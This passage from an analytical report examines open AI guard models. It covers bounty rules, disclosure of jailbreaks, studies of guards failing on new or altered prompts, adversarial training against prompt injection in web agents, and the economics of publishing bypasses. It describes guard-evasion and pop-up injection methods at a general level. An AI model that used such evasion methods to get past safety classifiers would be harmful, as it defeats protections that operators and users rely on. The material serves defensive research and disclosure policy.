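| OpenAI, safety bounty, March 2026 | None for jailbreaks, apart from private campaigns | Not named |
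| IBM, undated | A share of up to $100,000 | Granite Guardian, as part of a system |
| 0DIN, June 2026 | $500 to $1,000 | Not named |

Meta's position is open to some argument. In May 2026, Meta listed "Open source" among the technologies in its programme, so a bug in Prompt Guard's supporting code that let an attacker run commands would presumably qualify. But Meta's *Payout guidelines*, as they stood in August 2026, had no category for making a classifier give the wrong answer. The items that appear to concern generative AI range from $5,000 for "prompt smuggling", which Meta doesn't explain there, to up to $130,000 for access to a user's private content.

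A researcher who breaks an open guard model can therefore expect at most a small payment, and usually none. This affects who does the work. Much of it so far has come from academics, who need publications, and from security companies such as Mindgard and Robust Intelligence, which gain publicity from striking results. Both groups have a reason to publish however the maker responds.

### Two jailbreaks and eight chat services

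The CERT Coordination Center, a US-government-sponsored group at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of flaws to the companies concerned and publishes notes about them. In April 2025 it did this for two jailbreaks. Its note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211), describes one that worked on eight chat services and another that worked on seven of them. Both used ordinary conversation, with almost identical wording for each service.

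CERT notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March, and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, so the companies had 17 to 50 days' notice.

DeepSeek answered after three weeks. It had concluded that the model made up the "internal parameters" in the report's example, so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the report "a traditional jailbreak attack", not an architectural vulnerability, and said it would keep improving the model's protections. The note includes no statement from the other six.

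DeepSeek had a point about the leak, because made-up parameters are not a security breach. But its distinction doesn't settle whether the jailbreak was a vulnerability, because the CVE Program defines a vulnerability by its effect on security, whether or not the cause lies in a product's architecture. DeepSeek didn't deny that the jailbreak worked.

The note shows how poorly the usual form suits this kind of problem. CERT named DeepSeek among the services that the first jailbreak affected, but marked it "Not Affected" in the list of company responses. CERT also wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, although the list contains only DeepSeek's statement. The others may have replied in a form that CERT didn't publish. The note contains no CVE identifier, affected version number or detection rate, so a customer can't use it to check whether a service is still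 vulnerable.

CERT considered the jailbreaks low severity on their own, but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services, all of which were hosted. If CERT published a similar note about an open guard model, somebody would also have to find the people running it, and CERT would need to notify the companies that redistribute or build on the weights.

### Security flaw or expected error

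People who want bypasses to count as vulnerabilities can cite the CVE Program's definition, which includes behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy. Operators install prompt-attack detectors to enforce such policies, and a bypass lets an attacker violate them. They can also argue that when somebody breaks an open guard, operators must act because the maker can't do it for them, and a public identifier is the usual way to tell them. Meta's web page recommends a newer model than the original Prompt Guard, but that has no effect on programs that still download the original automatically. Security software might have flagged the old version if it had an identifier.

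The trouble with this proposal is that an identifier leads users to expect a fix. An entry for the first Prompt Guard would presumably have told users to install the second, and a scanner would have stopped warning them once they did. Yet Trendyol soon got many of its attacks past the second version too. Advisories for ordinary software don't promise that the new version has no other flaws, but users can at least expect it to stop the reported attack. Makers of guard models would have to test whether their new version does the same and publish the result.

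NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues the opposite. NVIDIA holds that a model that an attacker misleads is still doing what its parameters make it do, that such errors are a property of machine learning as a whole, and that the fault lies in the surrounding application. It compares this to a website that passes an attacker's commands to its database. The database works as designed, and the website's developers should have checked the input.

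NVIDIA proposes asking two questions before assigning an identifier to a model: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and repair it. It answers no to both in almost every case, and warns that entries for general weaknesses would clutter a catalogue meant for discrete, fixable ones.

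The argument is persuasive for a chat model but less so for a guard model. NVIDIA writes that when a malicious prompt succeeds, the failure is that "the application does not detect or bound adversarial queries". A guard model is meant to detect those queries. An operator who has installed NVIDIA's own jailbreak detector has already followed this advice, and can hardly be blamed for not adding a second detector to protect the first. The answer to NVIDIA's first question is therefore often yes for a guard model.

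NVIDIA's other question is harder to dismiss. One character-level method beat all six detectors that Hackett and colleagues tested, and operators would learn little more from six separate entries than that detectors of this kind share a weakness. On the other hand, operators could have repaired the 2024 Prompt Guard bypass, since a code fix existed within weeks. NVIDIA also accepts that a model trained on deliberately poisoned data may deserve an identifier, so it doesn't object in principle to cataloguing a particular set of weights.

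Another argument Google has used against paying for jailbreaks is that they affect only the user's own session. That may be true when someone tricks a chatbot into being rude, but it isn't true of a detector that screens web pages and emails for an AI agent, because the attacker writes the page or email and someone else's agent reads it. A content classifier is somewhere in between, since a user who gets past it may get help with harming other people.

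A sensible rule would treat repeatable methods of evasion as reportable, but not individual misses. The maker's published error rate already accounts for a guard missing some attacks. If one simple change makes the guard miss nearly all the attacks it used to catch, operators can no longer rely on the published detection rate, and they need to know. The 2024 Prompt Guard bypass was clearly a flaw of this kind. Existing bounty rules contain similar tests, such as OpenAI's 50% threshold and Anthropic's requirement that a jailbreak work across many topics.

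This leaves the word-level attacks, in which software searches for a new wording for each prompt. They are repeatable, but they exploit the general weakness of classifiers, so the maker has nothing specific to repair. They might fit the "abuse risk" category in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which Google defines as a way to misuse a product feature that can't simply be patched out, so the maker has to limit the damage at scale. Reporting such a weakness in a guard would lead to a warning and additional protections, and nobody would have to claim that a new version had solved it.

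### Proposals for shared reporting

Security teams rank ordinary flaws by severity so that they can repair the worst ones first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a standard score for the same reason, especially if nobody will ever eliminate them. (CVSS is the scoring system for software flaws.)

In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing they didn't already have, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores.

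The draft would be hard to apply to an open guard model. A guard produces only a verdict, so what attackers gain from fooling it depends on the model behind it. The same Prompt Guard bypass might be trivial when the guard protects a shop's chatbot and serious when it protects an agent that can send payments. A maker could still publish the two factors that concern the guard itself, how far detection falls and how much skill the method takes, and leave each operator to work out the consequences.

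Piao and colleagues also describe calls for standardised reports and for relays that pass a report along the supply chain. Relays would be particularly useful for open weights. A relay could have passed a report about Prompt Guard to Microsoft, DragonHPC and any other registered distributor on the day Meta received it. It could not have reached a developer who downloaded the file without registering.

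### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers may also hesitate to test a system if its owner could suspend their accounts or sue them. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. They asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow disclosure rules (a legal safe harbour), and to protect their accounts, with an independent appeal against any suspension (a technical safe harbour).

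OpenAI read a draft of the proposal and, in response, extended its legal protection to some research on model safety. Meta and Anthropic protected conventional security research, and each reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues considered this discretion the most important thing to change, since a company could use it to withdraw protection from anyone whose findings it disliked. In a later memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) pointed out that the US Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not yet for AI safety research.

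Open guard models reduce the need for some of this protection. Longpre and colleagues noted that many researchers chose Meta's Llama models because they could run them locally, without an account that a company could suspend. Anyone testing Prompt Guard has the same advantage, while Mindgard needed access to Microsoft's service to test Prompt Shield. The licence is still a risk, because Longpre and colleagues found that Meta could revoke the right to use even an open model at its discretion. Meta couldn't delete the researcher's copy, but using it after that could breach the contract.

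Developers have been slow to protect outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators. Later that year, Piao and colleagues found some kind of safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws, compared with 18% of the others. But a clause may cover only conventional security work. IBM (2025), for instance, protects good-faith testing of "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a researcher who breaks Granite Guardian outside the bounty has protection only if a bypass counts as either.

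On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording for companies that want to authorise good-faith research on AI systems. It complements HackerOne's 2022 statement for conventional security research. According to CyberScoop, HackerOne also meant it to build on the US Justice Department's decision, four years earlier, to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research. The new wording covers work on safety and unintended outputs, which the older protections often left out. It binds only companies that adopt it.

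Anthropic had not clearly adopted the AI safe harbour by May 2026. The field for it is blank in HackerOne's record of Anthropic's public bounty, though this may only mean that nobody had filled it in. Anthropic did drop one restriction that month when it closed an older disclosure programme, whose terms excluded "adversarial testing of our models" (Anthropic, 2026). The replacement omits that phrase, but Anthropic's promise not to sue still applies only if a researcher has acted in good faith "in our sole determination".

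## Late 2025 to December 2026: do newer guard models hold up better?

By late 2025, developers could choose open content classifiers from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the non-profit research institute Allen AI. Makers tend to promote these models with scores on public tests. IBM, for example, advertises that earlier versions of its Granite Guardian topped independent benchmarks. But a guard that scores well on published attacks may still miss unpublished ones, and a November 2025 study found that several leading guards did much worse on new attacks.

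### Ten guards and 145 new prompts

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts (935 harmful and 510 harmless) in 21 categories. Young took 1,300 of the prompts from public collections of jailbreaks, openly harmful requests and ordinary conversations. The other 145 were new, so no maker could have trained on them. Each guard classified every prompt once, and Young counted a verdict as correct if the guard flagged a harmful prompt or passed a harmless one.

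Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concluded that operators should choose a guard mainly by how well it performs on unfamiliar prompts.

But the two sets differ in their share of harmless examples as well as in novelty. The public set includes 500 harmless conversations, while only 10 of the new prompts are harmless. A guard that labeled everything harmless would score 38.5% on the public set and 6.9% on the new one, a drop of almost 32 points, even though it caught no attacks in either.

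Young's totals are enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set, but only as ranges, because Young doesn't report how each guard handled the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught | All harmless prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B (Alibaba) | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 91.2% |
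| WildGuard-7B (Allen AI) | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% | 91.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 88.0% |
| ShieldGemma-2B (Google) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B (NVIDIA) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% | 89.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B (Meta) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B (Google) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% | 95.9% |
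| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B (IBM) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 65.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 97.3% |

Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, from nine in ten of the public ones to about a third of the new ones. The larger Llama Guard 3 caught about a fifth of both the public and the new ones, so its 26-point drop in accuracy comes almost entirely from the harmless conversations.

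The table also weakens Young's suggestion that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may be the better choice where an operator expects new attacks. IBM's 3.3 8B model caught about as many of the new prompts and far more of the public ones, and it let through 88.0% of the harmless prompts, compared with 65.7% for the 5B model. The 5B model's results are similar across the two sets mainly because it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either one.

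### Whether the makers trained on the published attacks

A maker who wants a guard to catch jailbreaks will naturally train it on published ones. The guard may then learn the phrases and formats those jailbreaks share, but not how to recognise a harmful purpose expressed another way. Such a guard will score well on any test built from the same collections. Qwen3Guard's results fit this pattern. One of Young's public sources contains jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023, which Alibaba had plenty of time to find.

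But Young did not examine any maker's training data, and acknowledges that the gap could have other causes. The most obvious is that the new prompts may be harder. Many of the public prompts are openly harmful requests, and across all ten guards the error rate on one such collection was between 8.9% and 27.8%, depending on the category. The new prompts often include a respectable reason for the request. The error rate reached 96.8% on the 28 framed as corporate business and 76.6% on the 47 framed as research. A guard that had never seen either set would probably make more errors on the disguised requests too. The guards were also wrong on 55% to 57% of the old public jailbreaks, so publication does not make a jailbreak easy to catch.

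Some of the new "attacks" may not be attacks. Young's examples include a customer pleading for an exception to a shop's refund rules, and questions that a student or tradesperson might honestly ask. Alibaba had little reason to train a content classifier to flag a plea for a refund. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, so they applied the same definition of harm, but the models' makers may have used a different one.

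Young puts the margin of error for 145 prompts at 8.2 percentage points, which is too small to explain a 57-point fall. The small sample does make the results for individual categories unreliable, because several contain only ten prompts. Young also notes that the prompts may favour styles of attack that their author expected to succeed.

A fairer test of memorisation would use new prompts written in the same style as the old ones. If Qwen3Guard caught nine in ten of those, it would have learned the style and not just the examples, and its trouble with Young's prompts would come from their unfamiliar approach. The consequence for an operator is similar either way, because attackers can change their approach.

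### Guards that answered instead of judging

Two of the guards sometimes replied to the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. NVIDIA's did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. Young considers this worse than an ordinary miss because the guard itself may write the harmful text. In most applications, however, users never see the guard's output, so the danger depends on what the software does when it finds no verdict. If the developer has not planned for this, the software may let the prompt through.

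Missing verdicts probably also explain why Young's figures for Granite Guardian 3.2 5B don't add up to 100%. The model correctly flagged 49.9% of harmful prompts and passed only 12.5% as safe. The study's software presumably couldn't read the replies to the other 38% as either answer. An application that blocked every prompt with an unreadable reply would have stopped most of the harmful prompts, but also more harmless ones.

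Some guards' accuracy depended heavily on how the instruction was worded. When Young tried seven instruction formats, Qwen3Guard's accuracy stayed between 85.8% and 86.8%, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. ShieldGemma did better with a format named after Meta's Prompt Guard than with its own. A low score for ShieldGemma may therefore result as much from how a developer queries it as from what Google trained it to do.

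Young also found that smaller guards beat larger ones from the same maker. For Llama Guard 3, this is mostly because the small version flags more prompts overall. It caught more harmful prompts than the large version, but it passed only 64.1% of the harmless ones, while the large version passed 97.3%.

### Newer versions on altered requests

Young tested only one generation of most guards, so the study can't show whether makers are improving their guards. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, a September 2026 paper that introduces a competing guard, compares how old and new versions from two makers handle requests before and after alteration.

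| Guard | Harmful requests missed, unaltered | Harmful requests missed, altered | Harmless requests flagged, altered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 24% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 26% | 39% | 7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety 4B | 10% | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 8% | 15% | 5% |

NVIDIA's new model missed fewer than half as many altered requests as the old one, despite being half the size, and flagged only slightly more harmless ones. This looks like real progress, much like the improvement between Protect AI's two versions. Meta's gain is harder to judge because Llama Guard 4 also cut misses by more than half but tripled the false alarms. A more cautious threshold might have prevented some of the old model's misses too.

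In this test, neither maker's newer guard was better than its predecessor at catching harmful answers from the main model, so the newer versions gave no extra protection to an operator who relies on the guard to catch such answers after a bypass. Nemotron 3.5 missed 48% of harmful responses and its predecessor missed 42%, while Llama Guard 4 missed 69% and Llama Guard 3 missed 66%.

Qwen3Guard missed 15% of the altered requests here, but about two thirds of Young's new prompts. The most likely reason is that an altered request still has an openly harmful subject once the guard has deciphered the text, whereas Young's prompts hide their purpose. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* also marks two of the old NVIDIA model's scores on other tests with an "evaluation-leak flag", a warning that the model may have been trained on some of the test material. Young's suspicion about benchmark scores is therefore reasonable,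 though nobody has shown that it explains Qwen3Guard's result.

### Releases and replies since late 2025

OpenAI released its first two open-weight safety classifiers, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, on 29 October 2025. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes them as reasoning models that read a developer's policy and label content according to it. Developers can therefore respond to a new type of attack themselves by adding a sentence to the policy, much as they can add rules to LlamaFirewall. But this doesn't change the model's weights, so a weakness in how it reads altered text may remain however the policy is worded.

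Almost immediately after the release, security experts raised concerns that the way OpenAI had released the models could create new vulnerabilities and give companies a false sense of security (Fortune, 2025).

*CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that the smaller model was 84% to 98% accurate on several families of published jailbreaks. The ordinary 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model scored 48% to 57% on the same task for three of those families, so OpenAI's extra training made a large difference. However, these were fixed collections of known attacks, and OpenAI may have had access to some or all of them during training.

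The numbers in Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* look worse, but they are easy to misread because Cisco, which sells its own AI security product, treated the two classifiers as chatbots and tried to get prohibited content out of them. Single-message attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time on the larger model and 17.6% on the smaller. When the attacker could continue the conversation, the rates rose to 78.6% and 91.8%. The ordinary gpt-oss models resisted better in every comparison.

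Cisco acknowledges that OpenAI doesn't intend the classifiers for chat, but says it tested them as chat models because anyone can deploy an open model however they like. The result is a fair warning to developers considering one model for both chat and classification. The test didn't measure how often an attack makes the classifier give the wrong label, so it doesn't show a bypass of the guard. Cisco records no reply from OpenAI, and no public reply is known.

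NVIDIA released two guards within three months. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Content Safety* (2026), dated 16 March, describes a guard that extends its text classifier to prompts that include an image. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026) describes the successor, released on 2 June, which adds reasoning and support for developers' own policies. NVIDIA presents these as new features. The better results on altered requests may come from training on published bypasses, from the added reasoning or from a newer base model, in this case Google's Gemma.

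IBM replaced Granite Guardian 3.3 with version 4.1, which is built on a newer language model and includes more definitions of risk. IBM calls it a direct replacement, which should make upgrading easier than it was for Prompt Guard's users. In its announcement, IBM mentions neither Young's results nor any other published weakness, and gives no detection rate for new or altered attacks. However, according to NVIDIA's catalogue page *Granite Guardian 3.0 8B*, IBM trained that earlier version partly on synthetic examples informed by internal red-teaming, in which a company's own staff attack its systems.

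Young reports low scores for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. These are published weaknesses, but Young measured error rates and didn't propose a single repeatable method of evasion. Young writes that organisations deploying the tested models received the findings before publication, but doesn't name the organisations or record a reply from any of them. An organisation that deploys a guard may be a customer rather than its maker, so the notice may not have reached all the makers.

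### Training against an attacker that adapts

A maker can build an attacker into the training process instead of waiting for outsiders to publish attacks. *WARD* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train a guard for web agents, AI systems that click and type on websites for a user. WARD comes in two small open versions, with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters. It reads the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot, then reports whether the page contains a prompt injection, where the injection is and what it is meant to achieve.

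The researchers, most of them at the National University of Singapore, first trained WARD on about 177,000 examples, split almost evenly between harmless and malicious pages. They then added 21,000 more, half of which contained text aimed at the guard itself, such as an attempt to talk it into a "benign" verdict. Up to this point the training was conventional, with a fixed set of attacks. The last stage was a loop:

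1. An attacker model writes an injection for a particular page and goal. It keeps notes on its failed attempts and on what has worked on the same site.
2. A validator model discards attempts that aren't really malicious or wouldn't look plausible on the page.
3. The current guard classifies the page. If it catches the injection, the attacker gets the guard's reasoning and can try again, up to five attempts in all.
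4. The researchers keep the injections that got through, until they have ten for each site.
5. The guard trains on these together with harmless pages, and the attacker starts again on the updated guard.

The guard earns a full reward for a correct verdict and location, half for a correct verdict alone, and nothing for a wrong verdict. Without the harmless pages, it could earn rewards by calling everything malicious. Cao and colleagues ran the loop three times, using different websites each time.

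To measure the gain, they ran the same attacker on websites that were not in WARD's training data and gave it ten attempts per page. The attacker got past the smaller WARD on 28.75% of pages before the loop and about 5.6% after it. These percentages are consistent with 46 successes on 160 pages before the loop and 9 after.

That test favours WARD because the attacker was the same Gemini model that had trained it, working in the same way. A better test used PIArena, another group's attack software, with a different attacker model and text-only tasks such as summarising documents. Its attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against both versions of WARD, compared with 92% against the original Prompt Guard. On ordinary tasks, WARD wrongly flagged only about 0.3% of an agent's steps.

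Cao and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves. They also tested other makers' guards on their own collection of malicious pages, where the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 9.4% of attacks and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model caught 40.7%. Neither was designed for this task. Both read only text, so they can't detect an injection that appears only in a screenshot. The gpt-oss-safeguard result also depends on the policy the model receives.

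Other defences have looked just as strong in their developers' own tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, and for most of them the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most.

### An outside test of WARD

Six months after WARD's release, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Utah tested it on a kind of page it had not been trained on. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, they used pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices and contained no openly malicious instruction, but had a button that led somewhere harmful. They counted an attack as successful if the agent finished what the attacker wanted, such as downloading a file or typing into a fake sign-in page, before the guard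 raised an alarm.

WARD made almost no difference. The researchers then retrained the larger version on their own attack pages, with the results below. A browser agent gets a screenshot and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while a screen-only agent gets only the screenshot.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, browser agent | Attacks that succeeded, screen-only agent | Harmless pop-ups flagged, browser agent | Harmless pop-ups flagged, screen-only agent |
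|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | 92.0% | – | – |
| WARD, 2B | 87.0% | 91.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| WARD, 2B, retrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 38.9% |

These attacks were fixed pages that nobody had adjusted to get past WARD. The first failure is therefore the kind Young found, in which a guard does very well on familiar attacks and poorly on a new approach. WARD had stopped every attack in an earlier test with pop-ups, but the malicious purpose was explicit in those pop-ups.

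Retraining stopped the attacks but caused more false positives than most operators would accept. The retrained guard flagged three quarters of the harmless pop-ups shown to the browser agent. It also flagged more than 40% of harmless pop-ups from a different collection, where the original guard had flagged none. It seems to have learned to associate pop-ups with danger without learning to distinguish malicious ones from legitimate ones.

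WARD may not have had the information to do better. When it prepares a page, it keeps the visible text and the names of the page's elements, but probably drops the addresses that buttons lead to. If so, retraining can't teach it to distinguish two pop-ups that differ only in those addresses. The repair would have to include a code change that passes more of the page to the model.

Retraining may not always do this much harm. Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning on attack pages and don't mention adding harmless ones, which WARD's own training loop did to prevent this problem. The 0% also came from a favorable test, because the retrained guard faced the kind of pages it had just trained on and the attacker didn't get to adapt to the new guard.

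SnapGuard, a detector that analyses screenshots, cut successful attacks on the browser agent to 15.9% when the pages stayed the same. The rate rose to 80.6% when the attacker had up to ten rounds to revise each page. The attacker was an open model with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single good graphics card.

Retraining a content classifier has also given only partial protection. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, a new training method cut the success rate of one class of bypass to about 1%, but an attacker who could read the guard's scores still got past the guard.

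### A proof about guardrails, and the cost of a bypass

In December 2025, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST offered a mathematical reason why researchers might always find ways to break guard models. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. A journal published the paper in May 2026, and NIST announced it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

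Vassilev starts with a policy, which divides all possible prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and a checker *C* that enforces it. *C*(*T*, *p*) equals 1 only if the statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the checker can verify. The main theorem is that for any such checker there is a true statement *T* for which

*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*.

The checker cannot verify some true statement related to the policy. The proof uses the statement that every program that outputs a prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits, where *n* is some large number. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

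If the checker could verify the statement for some prompt, a program could search through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof. This program consists of fixed code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it outputs a prompt that supposedly no program that short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement.

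The argument from this theorem to guard models is weak. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, while a guard only has to determine whether a prompt is acceptable. The search program also goes through the unacceptable prompts one by one, which assumes that some program can recognise them, and that is what a perfect guard would do. A guard that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to NIST's wording, because it can't be bypassed, though nobody could use the system behind it. The experimental results are a better reason to expect that any useful guard will have bypasses.

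Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit prompt length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so in principle someone could check them all, but Vassilev points out that there are far too many.

Even if the theorem did prove that every guard has a bypass, it would not set a minimum on the attempts, computing time or skill needed to find one. It would apply equally to a guard that fails after one trivial change and to one that resists a government laboratory for ten years, a difference that would matter a great deal to an operator. Vassilev notes that the proof does not show attackers how to find a bypass, and that a prompt that beats the old policy may fail against an updated one.

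NIST therefore recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have.

By that standard, the 2024 version of Prompt Guard took almost no effort to break. WARD's training loop made one kind of attack harder, since ten attempts by a capable model failed on about 94% of pages, but another kind remained as easy as before.

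The regular updates that NIST recommends are also harder to deliver for an open guard than for a hosted filter, because each developer has to install them.

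## Does publishing a bypass help defenders or attackers?

Attackers can use a published bypass immediately, but a developer who runs an open safety classifier has to hear about the bypass, wait for a fix and install it. Whether publication still helps defenders depends mostly on how many attackers would have found the bypass anyway and how many developers act on the news.

### The two arguments

The argument for publication is:

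1. If a researcher can find a simple flaw, attackers will find it too, so silence protects users only briefly.
2. Makers repair flaws sooner when their customers know about them.
3. Operators who learn that a guard is easy to fool will stop relying on it alone.
4. Publication therefore prevents more harm than it causes.

The argument against it is:

1. Few attackers know a new method, and publication teaches it to many of them at once.
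2. Repairs reach only some of the installed copies of an open guard.
3. Attackers can rehearse on an open guard before they try a hosted filter, so people who never installed the open guard are also at risk.
4. Publication therefore causes more harm than it prevents.

The claim that publicity forces repairs is hard to test on guard models. Meta fixed the first Prompt Guard bypass after Robust Intelligence published it, but Meta had also received a private report and might have acted on that alone. Trendyol's findings also became public, but Meta has announced no repair for them. In 2004, the network security specialist Eric Rescorla wrote in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that no good data showed that embarrassing vendors improves ordinary software, and that some anecdotes suggested it doesn't.

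Private reports can also get little response. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a jailbreak of commercial chat models. OpenAI's support staff thanked the researchers and passed the findings on. The researchers got no meaningful feedback elsewhere, so they emailed people whose addresses they had found on Anthropic's papers, and one answered.

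Operators can learn not to rely on one filter by reading how far detection fell, without seeing the altered prompts. This benefit therefore supports publishing the result more than publishing the method. Operators who can't install a repair also benefit, since they can still limit what an AI agent may do without a person's approval. But the original Prompt Guard has millions of downloads a month, which suggests that some operators haven't heard about the bypass.

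An attacker can practise on an open guard whether or not anybody publishes a bypass, so the point about rehearsal is mainly an objection to releasing weights. The advantage that Hackett and colleagues measured was also small. A more serious problem is that the same character-level changes can work on both open and hosted guards, so publishing them for an open guard may also expose a hosted filter's customers.

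### Rescorla's case for keeping quiet

The other premises resemble ones that security researchers have argued about for decades. Rescorla compared two ways a software flaw can come to light. In one, a researcher finds it, and the maker announces the flaw and releases a fix at the same time. In the other, an attacker finds it first and exploits it privately until somebody notices, and the maker then announces and fixes it in the same way.

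Write *C*pub for the harm that attackers do once the flaw is public, and *C*priv for the harm they do during the private phase. A researcher who discloses the flaw brings about *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Call the probability of that *p*. Disclosure is then better only if

*p* (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If private exploitation does a quarter as much harm as public exploitation, disclosure reduces the expected harm only if the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

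Rescorla estimated the chance that two people will find the same flaw from the rate at which people report flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, reports should become rarer over time, and each remaining flaw has a good chance of being found again. If the supply is practically endless, two people will seldom find the same one. Rescorla took 1,391 flaws from a US government database and worked out how old each was when somebody reported it. When the flaws introduced from 1997 to 2000 were grouped by year, only the 1999 group had a clearly falling rate of discovery. The rate showed no reliable downward trend for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or two other systems.

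Rescorla then considered a case more favourable to disclosure, in which attackers eventually find every flaw. On the curve that best fitted the whole data set, half of the flaws would surface within about three years. Because most people would rather suffer a given harm later than now, economists discount future harm by a few per cent a year. At a discount rate of 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker would do at least 12% more harm than discovery by a researcher, and at 12% a year, about 52% more.

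Rescorla applied this conclusion only to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and thought research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. By that standard, the first demonstration that a trivial change defeats a guard is easier to justify than a later variation on it. Rescorla also wrote that faster patching would make disclosure more attractive by reducing *C*pub. Developers are slow to replace open guards, which makes disclosure less attractive for them.

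An open guard with a simple flaw may also have a much higher *p* than Rescorla found. When Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list that different people tend to find the same bugs, Rescorla answered that rediscovery needed more study. Robust Intelligence took less than a week to find the Prompt Guard flaw, which suggests that others could have found it quickly, though it doesn't show how many attackers were looking.

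AI is probably making it more likely that others will find the same bypass independently. *The 'Mythos Moment'*, by profserious, describes a test in which eight other models of various sizes all found the best-known software flaw discovered by Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. That flaw was already public, and finding one that nobody has pointed out may be harder. Still, an open safety classifier is convenient to search automatically for bypasses.

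*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this as a move from sparse to dense searching. It predicts that AI discovery of software flaws will eventually favour defenders, but that 2026 and 2027 will be rough because patches reach users slowly. According to profserious, fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos had found were patched by spring 2026. In Rescorla's terms, *p* is rising while *C*pub remains high, so the effect on the case for disclosure depends on which changes more.

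### Whether the flaws run out

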